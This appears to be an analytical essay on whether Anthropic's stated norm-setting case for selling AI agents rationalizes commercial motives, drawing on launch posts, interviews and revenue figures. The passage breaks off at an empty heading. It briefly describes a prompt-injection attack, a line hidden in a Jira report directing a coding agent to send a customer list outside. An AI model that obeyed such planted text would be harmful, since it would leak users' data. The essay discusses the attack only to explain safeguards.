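# Does Anthropic's norm-setting argument rationalize its business in AI agents?

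## What is Anthropic accused of when it says it builds agents to set norms?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company best known for Claude, a family of AI models that it sells as a chatbot, a programming tool and a service that other companies build into their own software. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are now its chief executive and president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to former employees, the founders left because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take AI safety seriously enough, and that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also played a part.

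Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The law therefore requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

Anthropic thinks that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies people have ever made, and it builds AI anyway. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values and behavior, calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, developers who care about safety should be among those at the front. The dispute here is about applying that reasoning to one kind of product, AI agents.

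### Agents, Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task. It can open files, run commands and send messages, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post from April 2026, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own steps and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and adjusts the plan, then repeats this loop until it has finished or needs to ask a person something.

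The same post divides an agent into four parts: the model, which does the reasoning; the "harness", meaning the instructions and limits the model works under; the tools, which are programs it can operate, such as email or a calendar; and the environment it runs in, which determines what files and systems it can reach. A well-trained model can still do damage if its harness is badly configured or it has too much access, so an agent's safety depends on product decisions as well as training.

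Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. The company released a preview in February 2025 and the general version that May. Claude Code can work on a programmer's own machine, reading and changing project files and running any command the programmer could type.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as an open standard, free for anyone to use. Before MCP, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers had to write a separate connector for every new source of data. Ten AI applications and twenty data sources could need two hundred connectors. Under MCP, the owner of each data source sets up one "server" that offers the data in a standard form, and the maker of each application builds one "client" that can connect to any server, so the same setup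 needs thirty pieces of software. Anthropic has since given the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation.

Suppose an online shop mistakenly applies each discount code twice. Someone in customer service reports this in Jira, a program companies use to track tasks and faults, and a programmer asks Claude Code to deal with the report. The agent fetches the report through the MCP server for Jira. (Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code includes Jira among its examples of MCP connections.) It runs the shop's automated tests and reads the resulting error, then searches the project for the file that calculates prices, rewrites the faulty lines and runs the tests again. If they pass, it adds a note to the report in Jira. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives much the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests.

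Even this small job depends on choices that somebody at Anthropic had to make. One is whether the agent asks before it changes a file. In Claude Code's "Manual" mode, it does. In "Auto" mode, now the usual default for new sessions, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) checks most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, and the programmer sees far fewer questions. Another choice is how to handle prompt injection, an attack in which someone might hide a line in the Jira report telling the agent to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. A developer has to decide how much effort to spend on resisting such attacks and how much access to give the agent in the meantime. Every company that builds agents faces these decisions, and the "norms" in the norm-setting argument are the answers that become customary.

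### The argument in premises

Anthropic's case for building agents draws on claims that it has made in several places, some of them about AI in general. Put together, they give the following argument:

1. Companies will build and sell agents whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The practices of early, widely used agents shape the practices that other developers copy.
3. A safety-focused company will choose safer practices than its competitors would.
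4. Only a company whose agents have real users has this kind of influence.
5. Therefore, a safety-focused company should build and sell agents.

Anthropic comes closest to saying this about agents in particular in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, where it hopes that its principles can "help establish emerging standards". The broader idea is older than that framework. The company calls it a "race to the top", in which careful developers succeed commercially and their rivals have to become careful too to keep up. One of the company values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* is to keep setting the industry's bar for safety and to push others to do the same. The best source for the fourth premise is Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where the company ties its ability to start such a race to its technical and commercial viability.

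The norm-setting argument is often made alongside a different one. When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, in October 2024, it argued in *Developing a computer use model* that it was better to introduce the skill while models were still fairly weak, so that safety problems could be addressed "before the stakes are too high". This early-learning argument could be right even if no other company ever copied Anthropic. A developer can also learn a good deal about what goes wrong from a limited release, whereas it needs a large share of the market to set an industry's customs.

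The norm-setting argument depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had not built agents. Its first premise looks safe, since several of Anthropic's competitors sell agents, but Anthropic's own releases helped push agents forward. If agents would otherwise have come a year later or in a weaker form, Anthropic's participation had a downside that the premise leaves out. *Claude's Constitution*, to its credit, puts an "if" before the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless.

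Some evidence supports the second premise. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would too, according to press reports listed in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. So rivals do sometimes copy Anthropic. But MCP is a way of connecting tools to models, and a developer can use it while giving its agent hardly any safeguards. Supporting the premise requires evidence that caution spreads, which is harder to find.

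Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's founding rationale, complains that Anthropic never explains whether other laboratories would take any notice of its safety work. This is slightly too harsh, because the essay Matuschak was reading, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), suggests that other developers have a reason to invest in safety research if it makes models more valuable to customers. But this reason applies only to safety measures that pay for themselves. Rivals have no commercial reason to copy a measure that annoys customers or slows the product down, and a good example would matter most for those measures.

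Customers also have to be able to tell safe agents from unsafe ones before they can reward the safe ones. At present they mostly cannot, which makes a race to the top on safety difficult. Anthropic itself pointed out in April 2026 that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that companies' tests of their own systems are not independently checked.

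The third premise, that a safety-focused company will make safer choices, is a prediction, though it can sound like a definition of "safety-focused". It is a fairly demanding prediction, because a company that sells agents faces the same pressure as its competitors to make them fast and convenient. The safer choice is also not always easy to identify. An agent that asks permission at every step looks cautious, but Anthropic reports that users who get too many requests sometimes stop reading them.

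The word "only" makes the fourth premise too strong. Governments, standards bodies, large customers and academic researchers all influence how companies build things, and most of them sell no agents. Anthropic itself recommends, in its post on trustworthy agents, that standards bodies such as NIST, the US government's standards institute, maintain shared tests. It is easier to defend the premise that a company with real users learns things outsiders do not, and that its competitors have to take notice of it. This supports the weaker conclusion that selling agents is one useful way to influence the industry.

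Even if all four premises are true, it could still be a mistake for a safety-focused company to sell agents, if its products sped up a dangerous competition by more than its good example made that competition safer. The argument needs a fifth premise, that the benefit outweighs the harm. Anthropic recognized this trade-off early on. Its 2023 essay said the company must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating "the deployment of dangerous technologies". But acknowledging the trade-off does not establish that the benefit is greater.

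### The accusation

The simplest version of the critics' charge is that Anthropic wanted to sell agents because they make money, as Claude Code has done on a large scale. The norm-setting argument, they say, reaches exactly the conclusion a profit-seeking company would want, and Anthropic found premises to fit it.

Anthropic is accused of rationalization, which means giving a reason for a choice that it made, or would have made anyway, on other grounds. The accusation doesn't require that anyone lied, because people can believe their own rationalizations. Able people who have thought about AI risk for years will produce better rationalizations than most.

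That definition covers two versions of the charge. The stronger version is that money was the real reason. The weaker version is only that money would have been enough, and Anthropic would have built Claude Code even if nobody there had thought of the norm-setting argument. The weaker version is easier to establish and does less damage, since it could be true even if the founders care a great deal about safety.

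The charge has force because the norm-setting argument, unlike the early-learning argument, has no natural stopping point. A developer eventually learns what a release can teach, but more users always mean more influence, so the norm-setting argument supports whatever increases sales. Askell and colleagues go further and describe Claude's commercial success as "central to our mission", since revenue pays for research and gives the company more say over policy and industry norms. That may be true, but once revenue counts as a means to safety, nearly every profitable decision has a safety justification, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or profit motivated it.

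Anthropic rejects the charge. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, paraphrases the company as saying that its values are not window dressing for purely commercial motives. In its account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it created to help govern the company, Anthropic has also said that the public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. If so, those decisions are not evidence for either side, because a company devoted to safety and a company devoted to profit would have made them in the same way.

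An interested party's argument deserves a closer look than a disinterested party's, but the party's interest proves little about whether the argument is wrong. A baker who argues that the town needs bread has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the town may still need bread.

### Soundness and motive

People who discuss Anthropic often confuse the question of whether the norm-setting argument is sound with the question of whether it is why the company builds agents. The argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, but that doesn't settle what Anthropic's motive is. Anthropic could have built agents for the money even if the argument is sound, in which case it did the right thing for a commercial reason. Its leaders could also sincerely believe the argument even if it is bad.

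Evidence about Anthropic's motives often doesn't help show whether its example influences rival developers, and vice versa. Even if Anthropic's executives were found to have talked only about revenue, rivals might still follow the company's example, and proof that they do would not explain why Anthropic set it.

Anthropic's motive is hard to identify because the company has more than 5,000 people, and its founders, engineers, salespeople and investors can all want the same product for different reasons. The most useful question is which consideration made the difference. Would Anthropic have sold agents if the safety case for them had collapsed? Would it have sold them if they had earned nothing? The second question is less helpful than it looks, because a company that wants money in order to pursue safety would also give up an unprofitable product.

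Anthropic's motive matters mainly because it helps predict the company's conduct, even if the argument can be judged without it. While safety and revenue favor the same choice, it hardly matters which one motivates the company. When they conflict, we should expect a company that built agents for safety to accept the lost revenue, and one that built them for revenue to look for a reason not to.

This is also the only point where the two questions overlap. The third premise holds that a safety-focused company will choose safer practices than its competitors. If commercial motives determine Anthropic's choices whenever those choices become expensive, then Anthropic is not the kind of company the premise describes. The norm-setting argument might then apply to another company but not to Anthropic.

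## What reasons has Anthropic given for releasing agents, and when did it give them?

A company can write down a good argument for its products even after they have succeeded. If the norm-setting argument is why Anthropic went into agents, we would expect some trace of it from before Claude Code was earning money.

Anthropic has given four kinds of reason for releasing agents. Two are norm-setting and early learning. The third, the funding argument, is that revenue pays for safety research and gives the company influence. The fourth is that agents are useful to the people who buy them. Any software company would say this about its product, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic. The four reasons are compatible, and Anthropic has often given more than one at once.

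### Before agents: 2023

Anthropic had no agents to justify when it published its essay on core views in March 2023. It wrote that nobody yet knew whether future AI systems would act independently or merely generate information for people. The essay argued for building large models because safety researchers needed them. Anthropic thought that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models.

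That is a reason to build a powerful model and keep it in the laboratory, and for a while Anthropic did roughly that. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time of the essay it had begun to release Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating what its best models could do.

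The essay doesn't make the funding argument or discuss how money might affect Anthropic itself. The company warned that competitive races could lead corporations to deploy untrustworthy systems, but Matuschak fairly complains that it never considered the incentives of its own founders, funders and employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up.

The phrase "race to the top" isn't in the essay either. Anthropic used the idea later in 2023, when it introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The general form of the norm-setting argument is therefore more than a year older than Claude Code. Anthropic can't have invented the argument to defend Claude Code, but it may have borrowed it for that purpose.

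### Computer use, October 2024

Anthropic gave a real safety argument when it released computer use as a public beta in October 2024. To use a computer, Claude looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels the cursor has to move to reach the right button, and clicks. Anthropic had trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no access to the internet. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

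Anthropic made the early-learning argument, which depended on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published rules on safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Under the RSP, Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. It assessed the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including computer use, at Level 2, so its existing safeguards were enough. Later models would need Level 3 or Level 4 safeguards because they would pose catastrophic risks, and computer use might make those risks worse. Anthropic judged it "likely better" to introduce computer use in a Level 2 model, and start dealing with the problems there, than to add it first to a much more dangerous model.

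This is a decent argument for releasing computer use now rather than later, but it leaves out the options of never releasing it or of trying it with a small group of testers first. Also, once models need Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic can't use the same argument to justify giving them new powers unless it changes what counts as early.

In the announcement, Anthropic first argued that so much modern work happens on computers that a model able to operate ordinary software would "unlock a huge range of applications". It also advertised a lead over its competitors. On OSWorld, a test of how well models carry out tasks on a computer, Claude scored 14.9%, and the next-best model that also worked from screenshots scored 7.7%. People generally score between 70% and 75%.

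In the 2023 essay, Anthropic gave being well ahead of the public state of the art as a reason to hold Claude back. Nineteen months later, in October 2024, it released a skill in which Claude scored about twice as high as its nearest rival, and used that lead to promote the release. A published score also gives competitors a target. If Anthropic was worried about speeding up the field, the release had a downside that Anthropic didn't mention in its announcement.

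Anthropic could reply that a model scoring 14.9% isn't much of a danger. It described the skill as "slow and often error-prone", and during one recorded demonstration Claude left its task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. The company also thought that computer use mainly made it easier for a model to apply abilities it already had. These points are reasonable and fit well with the early-learning argument for starting while the skill was poor. But they only address what Claude might do, and the worry in 2023 was partly about how other companies might respond.

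In its October 2024 announcement, Anthropic gave a clear safety reason for releasing an agent, before it had a coding agent to sell. But it did not make the norm-setting argument that its example would make other developers' agents safer.

### The Model Context Protocol, November 2024

A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, it wrote that even the best models were cut off from the data they needed, and that MCP aimed to help models "produce better, more relevant responses". None of the reasons it gave concerned safety.

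Anthropic came closest to a safety claim in the launch text when it promised "secure, two-way connections". It didn't explain what made the connections secure, and it didn't mention prompt injection, although it had warned about that attack in the computer-use announcement. The omission is a little odd, because connecting a model to more outside material gives an attacker more places to hide instructions.

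In April 2026 Anthropic gave a different reason for having made MCP an open standard. It wrote that open protocols let developers design security "into the infrastructure once" instead of patching it together for each deployment. It also argued that open protocols keep companies competing on the quality and safety of their agents rather than on who controls the connections. This is a good norm-setting reason, but Anthropic gave it seventeen months after the decision and did not include it in the text it wrote at the time.

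That absence may not mean Anthropic had no safety reasons, since a launch post is an advertisement to developers, who mostly want to know what the product does, and a company may have reasons it doesn't publish. But Anthropic had devoted a whole section of the computer-use announcement to safety just a month before, so it was evidently willing to put safety reasons in a launch post when it had them.

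The 2026 explanation also covers only why Anthropic made MCP open, not why it wanted agents to have easier access to company data. Anthropic probably built MCP because it was useful, and security may have been one reason to make it open.

### Claude Code and the framework for agents, 2025

Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code in February 2025, together with a new model. It said its goal was "to better understand how developers use Claude for coding", so that it could improve later models. This resembles the early-learning argument in that Anthropic released something early to learn from it. But that argument is about safety problems, and here Anthropic described something closer to ordinary product research. It told programmers who joined the preview that their feedback would shape the product.

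The section on building responsibly in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* is about the model rather than the agent. In it the company reported extensive safety testing with outside experts, and referred readers to a longer document for its work on prompt injection in computer use. It also said the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals, an improvement customers would notice. Anthropic wrote that the agent, Claude Code, kept the user "in the loop at every step", and that in early tests it had finished in one pass tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. The company did not say that it was releasing Claude Code to study safety.

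Anthropic introduced the norm-setting reason in August 2025, in its framework for trustworthy agents. The company hoped the framework would help establish standards and contribute to an "ecosystem where agents align with human values". It argued that it was crucial for developers like itself to build agents well because companies were adopting them so quickly.

By then Claude Code was a commercial success. *How Claude Code is built* (Gergely, 2025) reported in September that the product was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and that usage had grown more than tenfold in the three months after its general release in May.

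A critic will find the order suspicious, because Anthropic launched the product on the grounds that it was useful, then made money from it, and published norms afterward. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that a company setting standards for agents before building any would have been guessing. Much of Anthropic's framework describes choices it had already made in Claude Code. For example, Claude Code could read files in its working directory without asking, but by default it needed permission before changing anything.

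The framework is a set of principles for building agents, covering human control, transparency, alignment with what users want, privacy and security. It contains no argument for selling them. A developer could accept all of these principles and still think that Anthropic should have kept Claude Code to itself. Readers have to supply the step from "agents should follow good norms" to "we should sell agents so that they do", perhaps with help from what the company had been saying about a race to the top since 2023.

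### The constitution, January 2026

Anthropic made the funding argument most plainly in January 2026, in the constitution's passage on research, influence and "industry norms". In that passage, influence comes from commercial success itself, so an equally successful company with careless agents would presumably have just as much. In the norm-setting argument, by contrast, other developers copy Anthropic because its practices are good and visibly work. The funding argument is therefore a reason to sell a great deal, but not to sell agents in particular, or to make them safer than a competitor's except where safety helps sales.

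Anthropic seems to have seen the danger. In the same document, it accepted that it must be willing to give up commercial success when its mission requires it, despite strong incentives not to. A company should say this if revenue really is only a means, but it is also easy to say in a year when revenue is rising.

### Two accounts of one launch

In February 2026, a year after the preview of Claude Code, two people who had been present for the decision to release it gave differing accounts of the reasons.

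The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how the company came to build a coding agent when it hadn't obviously needed to. Amodei said that around the beginning of 2025, he thought Anthropic's models had become good enough to speed up its own research, so he encouraged staff to experiment with them. Staff needed a program for using the models, and the one that became Claude Code spread quickly. Anthropic had many hundreds of programmers who were at least somewhat like its customers, so Amodei concluded that "we already have product market fit" and that the company should launch it.

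"Product-market fit" means having made something that people want to buy. Amodei gave no safety reason in that answer, though Patel's question was a good opening for one. We shouldn't read too much into this, because Patel was asking how Anthropic had come to lead a crowded market, which is a business question, and Amodei talked about safety at length elsewhere in the interview. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made the pressure harder to bear.

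Boris Cherny, who created and runs Claude Code, has said that Anthropic released it early to study its safety. In Versolexis' *Head of Claude Code*, an edited transcript of his appearance on Lenny's Podcast, Cherny says there are three ways to study whether a model is safe. Researchers can look inside the model, test it in artificial conditions, or watch what it does when people use it. He says Anthropic released Claude Code early to do the third kind of study. He adds that staff had used it for four or five months before the release, because it was the first big coding agent and the team wasn't sure it was safe.

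Cherny repeated the main point in March. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), the interviewer recalled an internal debate over whether to keep Claude Code private because it was making Anthropic's engineers so much more productive. Cherny confirmed this and said the company decided to release it "so that we can study safety in the wild". Cherny went further and described product at Anthropic as a "thing tacked onto the side" of a research laboratory. That description is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement to Patel a few weeks earlier that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year.

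According to the interviewer, the argument for keeping Claude Code private was that it gave Anthropic's own engineers an advantage. If that is right, both options were good for business, and neither would have been a sacrifice for safety.

Cherny's account of the launch meeting largely fits Amodei's. Cherny remembered that Amodei and others looked at a chart of internal use that rose almost straight up, and that Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use the tool. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports the same exchange. It is the one moment from the meeting that Cherny has recounted, and it is about demand. But people remember surprising moments better than dull ones, and a sensible discussion of safety could easily have taken place that nobody has described.

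The safety account also doesn't explain why Cherny first built Claude Code, which seems to have had more to do with curiosity than with any argument about norms or markets. Cherny had recently joined Anthropic, wanted to learn how its programming interface worked, and wrote a small chat program that ran in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Cherny let the model run commands as an experiment. On Lenny's Podcast, however, Cherny said that Anthropic had broadly known it wanted some sort of coding product, and that it saw coding, then tool use, then computer use as the path for developing safe AI.

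### Can the safety account be tested?

No release date could count against Cherny's explanation. It says that Anthropic released Claude Code early because it wanted to study safety, but first waited because it had doubts about safety. The same two considerations would also have explained a release in November 2024 or the following summer.

That doesn't make it false. Drug companies also give a new drug to a few people before they give it to many, and concern for patients explains both why they hold back and why they go ahead. When we believe them, it's because they write down in advance what they are looking for, how many patients they need, and what result would make them stop. Cherny gave no such details about the decision to release Claude Code. It would help a great deal to know which safety question Anthropic's own engineers couldn't answer by using the tool, and what answer would have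 kept it off the market.

The claim about months of internal use is easier to check. By Gergely's account, Cherny joined in September 2024 and started on prototypes, and a version was ready for colleagues in November. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day, and half had used it by the fifth. The preview came out the following February. So "four or five months" is right only if we count from around the first prototype, when Cherny was working alone. Wide internal use lasted about three months. Some of the wait may well have been caution, but some of it was the time Cherny needed to build the tool.

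Faulty memory may explain some of the confusion. Amodei dates the push for internal use to around the start of 2025, but half the engineers had taken up the tool by then. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that he thought general release came in February, when it came in May. These mistakes are minor, but Amodei and Cherny were recalling events a year later and had every reason to think well of the decision. The February 2025 announcement is better evidence of what Anthropic was thinking at the time.

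Cherny has also given commercial reasons for releasing quickly. On Lenny's Podcast, Cherny said that speed had been the team's only advantage early on, and the only way to compete in a very crowded market. Cherny also said that the company has to release things early to find out what people want, when discussing a later product that put Claude Code into Anthropic's desktop app for people who don't program. A team would have released Claude Code early whether it wanted to study safety or to beat its competitors.

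Anthropic appears to have learned something about safety from having users. In its April 2026 post, it described research on how people work with its agents. Users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, but Claude stops to check with them about twice as often. A company could hardly learn this by testing a model on its own. However, any company that studies how customers use its software will learn things, including about safety, whether or not it released the software for that purpose.

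### The reasons set against the money

The table lists these statements in order. "Large agent revenue" means substantial sales of Anthropic's own agents, not of models that other companies used to build theirs.

| Date | Product or statement | Main reasons given | Large agent revenue yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Essay on core views (no agent) | Safety research needs large models | No |
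| October 2024 | Computer use | Early learning; usefulness | No |
| November 2024 | MCP | Usefulness | No |
| February 2025 | Claude Code preview | Usefulness; learning how developers use it | No |
| August 2025 | Framework for agents | Norm-setting | Yes |
| January 2026 | Claude's constitution | Funding research and influence | Yes |
| February and March 2026 | Claude Code, in retrospect | Demand (Amodei); early learning (Cherny) | Yes |
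| April 2026 | MCP, in retrospect | Norm-setting, through shared security | Yes |

The timing supports the early-learning reason better than the norm-setting reason. Anthropic gave the early-learning reason for computer use before it had any agent revenue to defend. It applied the norm-setting reason to agents only once Claude Code was selling well, although the broader idea dates from 2023. In 2026, Anthropic's people gave safety reasons for both Claude Code and MCP, but those reasons do not appear in the original announcements.

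Even a "No" in the last column doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because people build products for money they expect to make. Anthropic had reason to expect a lot of it in 2024, since its Sonnet models had been popular with programmers since that June and other companies were already building coding tools on them. Gergely reports that in November 2024, three months before the preview, Cherny felt fairly confident after five days of internal use that Claude Code could be a hit outside the company. Ruling out a commercial motive would take evidence that Anthropic released an agent it expected to earn very little, and nobody involved has described Claude Code that way.

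## How much does Anthropic earn from Claude Code?

On 12 February 2026, about a year after releasing the preview of Claude Code, Anthropic announced that the product's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the statement in a post. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue projected over a year, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The figure means that Anthropic was collecting about $210 million a month from Claude Code, not that it had already collected $2.5 billion.

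Claude Code's annual revenue run-rate was over $500 million in September 2025, and Anthropic said that it reached $1 billion in November, six months after general release. It then more than doubled in the first six weeks of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the whole company's revenue at $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, or about $2.3 billion at an annual rate. Claude Code alone was slightly above that rate by February 2026.

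Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. But Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, notes that the prospectus contains few concrete product figures.

### Claude Code's share of the business

Anthropic has announced its total revenue run-rate much more often than Claude Code's. Willison (2026) collected the company's statements from the end of 2025 to May 2026. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives a figure for the end of July, based on an unnamed person. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the October figure to a regulatory filing.

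| Date | Claude Code run-rate | Company run-rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $1.25 billion at most | About $9 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | $14 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | No company figure | Over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | No company figure | Over $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | No company figure | Over $65 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | No company figure | About $81 billion |

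In February, Claude Code accounted for about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue ($2.5 billion of $14 billion), up from at most about 14% at the end of 2025 ($1.25 billion of $9 billion). Over those six weeks, Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by about $5 billion, and Claude Code contributed at least $1.25 billion of that growth, or about a quarter.

An estimate of about $8 billion for May 2026 also circulates online. We should be wary of it, because whoever produced it may have assumed that Claude Code's share was still 18%, as it was in February. That share of May's $47 billion would be $8.4 billion.

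The share may well have gone up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation* attributes the growth to $30 billion mainly to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026. But it doesn't divide the growth between the two products.

### Money from other companies' agents

The 18% understates how much Anthropic depends on agents. Anthropic also sells Claude through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It charges those companies by the amount of text the model processes. Some of them make their own coding agents. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, have offered Claude to their users. When a programmer uses Claude through one of these products, Anthropic gets paid, but the money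 isn't Claude Code revenue.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large this business is. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元* that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates 75% to 85% of the run-rate comes from the programming interface and only 5% from consumer subscriptions. But a business can also pay by usage to have Claude sort its mail or summarize contracts, which needn't involve an agent. Agents' share in February was more than 18%, and probably much more.

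On the other hand, 18% probably overstates what Anthropic would have lost by withdrawing Claude Code alone. Some Claude Code users would have moved to other agents that run on Claude, so Anthropic would have kept part of their spending.

This complicates the accusation a little. Anthropic could have made a lot of money from agents without building one, by selling its models to companies that did. But it had commercial reasons to build its own. A company that sells only the model depends on customers who can replace it with a competitor's, perhaps without their own users minding much. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on companies and investments, described Claude Code as Anthropic's "moat", meaning what keeps rivals from taking its customers, and credited it with 54% of enterprise coding.

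### How far to trust a run-rate

Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, and its run-rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion, according to Lorica (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO*. The run-rate was higher because sales had grown so fast that the latest month brought in about twice as much as the average month.

The $9 billion turned out to be much too low as a forecast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). So run-rates don't necessarily exaggerate revenue, but they do make it look more certain than it is. They assume that customers will keep spending as they did last month, and most of Anthropic's customers haven't committed to that.

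Willison repeats a good example that Axios got from an anonymous source. A company reportedly spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had forgotten to limit its employees' use. Multiplied by twelve, that spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run-rate, more than twice Claude Code's entire run-rate in February.

Some people have also doubted the numbers because they come from Anthropic. Willison replies that Anthropic published them while raising money, when lying to investors would have been securities fraud. The detailed, audited-style figures in later filings are also consistent with them. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first. The run-rates imply that monthly sales rose from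 about $0.75 billion to $2.5 billion over the first quarter. If they rose steadily, the quarter's total would be just under $5 billion. But this checks only the company's total revenue, and there is no similar check on the figure for Claude Code.

Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Companies put such warnings in every prospectus, but Anthropic's growth really is uncertain.

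### What Anthropic told investors about agents

Anthropic's prospectus presents agents as central to what the company sells. In the passages that Rijo quotes, Anthropic calls its service for developers an "agentic development environment" and says Claude Code "shifted the market's understanding" of what AI could do. It also reports that customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after launch. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, so that users can ask a question and hand over a task in the same conversation. Franzen describes the company's longer-term ambition to have millions of copies of Claude working on assignments that last for weeks.

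It is hard to conclude from these passages that Anthropic sells agents mainly to demonstrate good practice, although we should expect a company to emphasize growth when it is selling shares.

Programmers seem to be especially valuable customers. Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic may hope that Cowork will lead these users to spend more, which would make its revenue less dependent on coding but still as dependent on agents.

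The business also relies heavily on a few buyers. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. Anthropic also has 11,900 customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier.

Nearly half of the revenue in the first half of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that all three are also Anthropic's investors, computing suppliers and competitors.

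Competition cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, through price cuts on new models and discounts to customers, although growth in usage more than made up for this. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate had reached $40 billion by August, but cautions that the two companies may not measure revenue in the same way.

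Sales also leave out the value of coding agents to Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Anthropic's researchers would presumably need very good coding agents for that work. On this reading, Anthropic would have had a competitive reason to build a coding agent even if it had never sold one, though not a reason to release it.

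### When safety is good for business

Anthropic also told investors how agents could hurt the company. Franzen reports that it warned that people may be unable to review agents' work fast enough, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. A bad enough accident could cost more than insurers can cover. So even a company that cared only about money would want its agents not to delete customers' files or leak their data.

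It would also want to keep its staff. Anthropic warned that employees, many of whom joined because of its safety mission, might leave if they thought the company was failing that mission. That gives even a cynical executive a reason to take some safety measures, and to talk about safety whether or not the measures are any good.

But some kinds of caution reduce revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and a company that catches such customers sooner gives up some of it.

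### The incentive to keep selling agents

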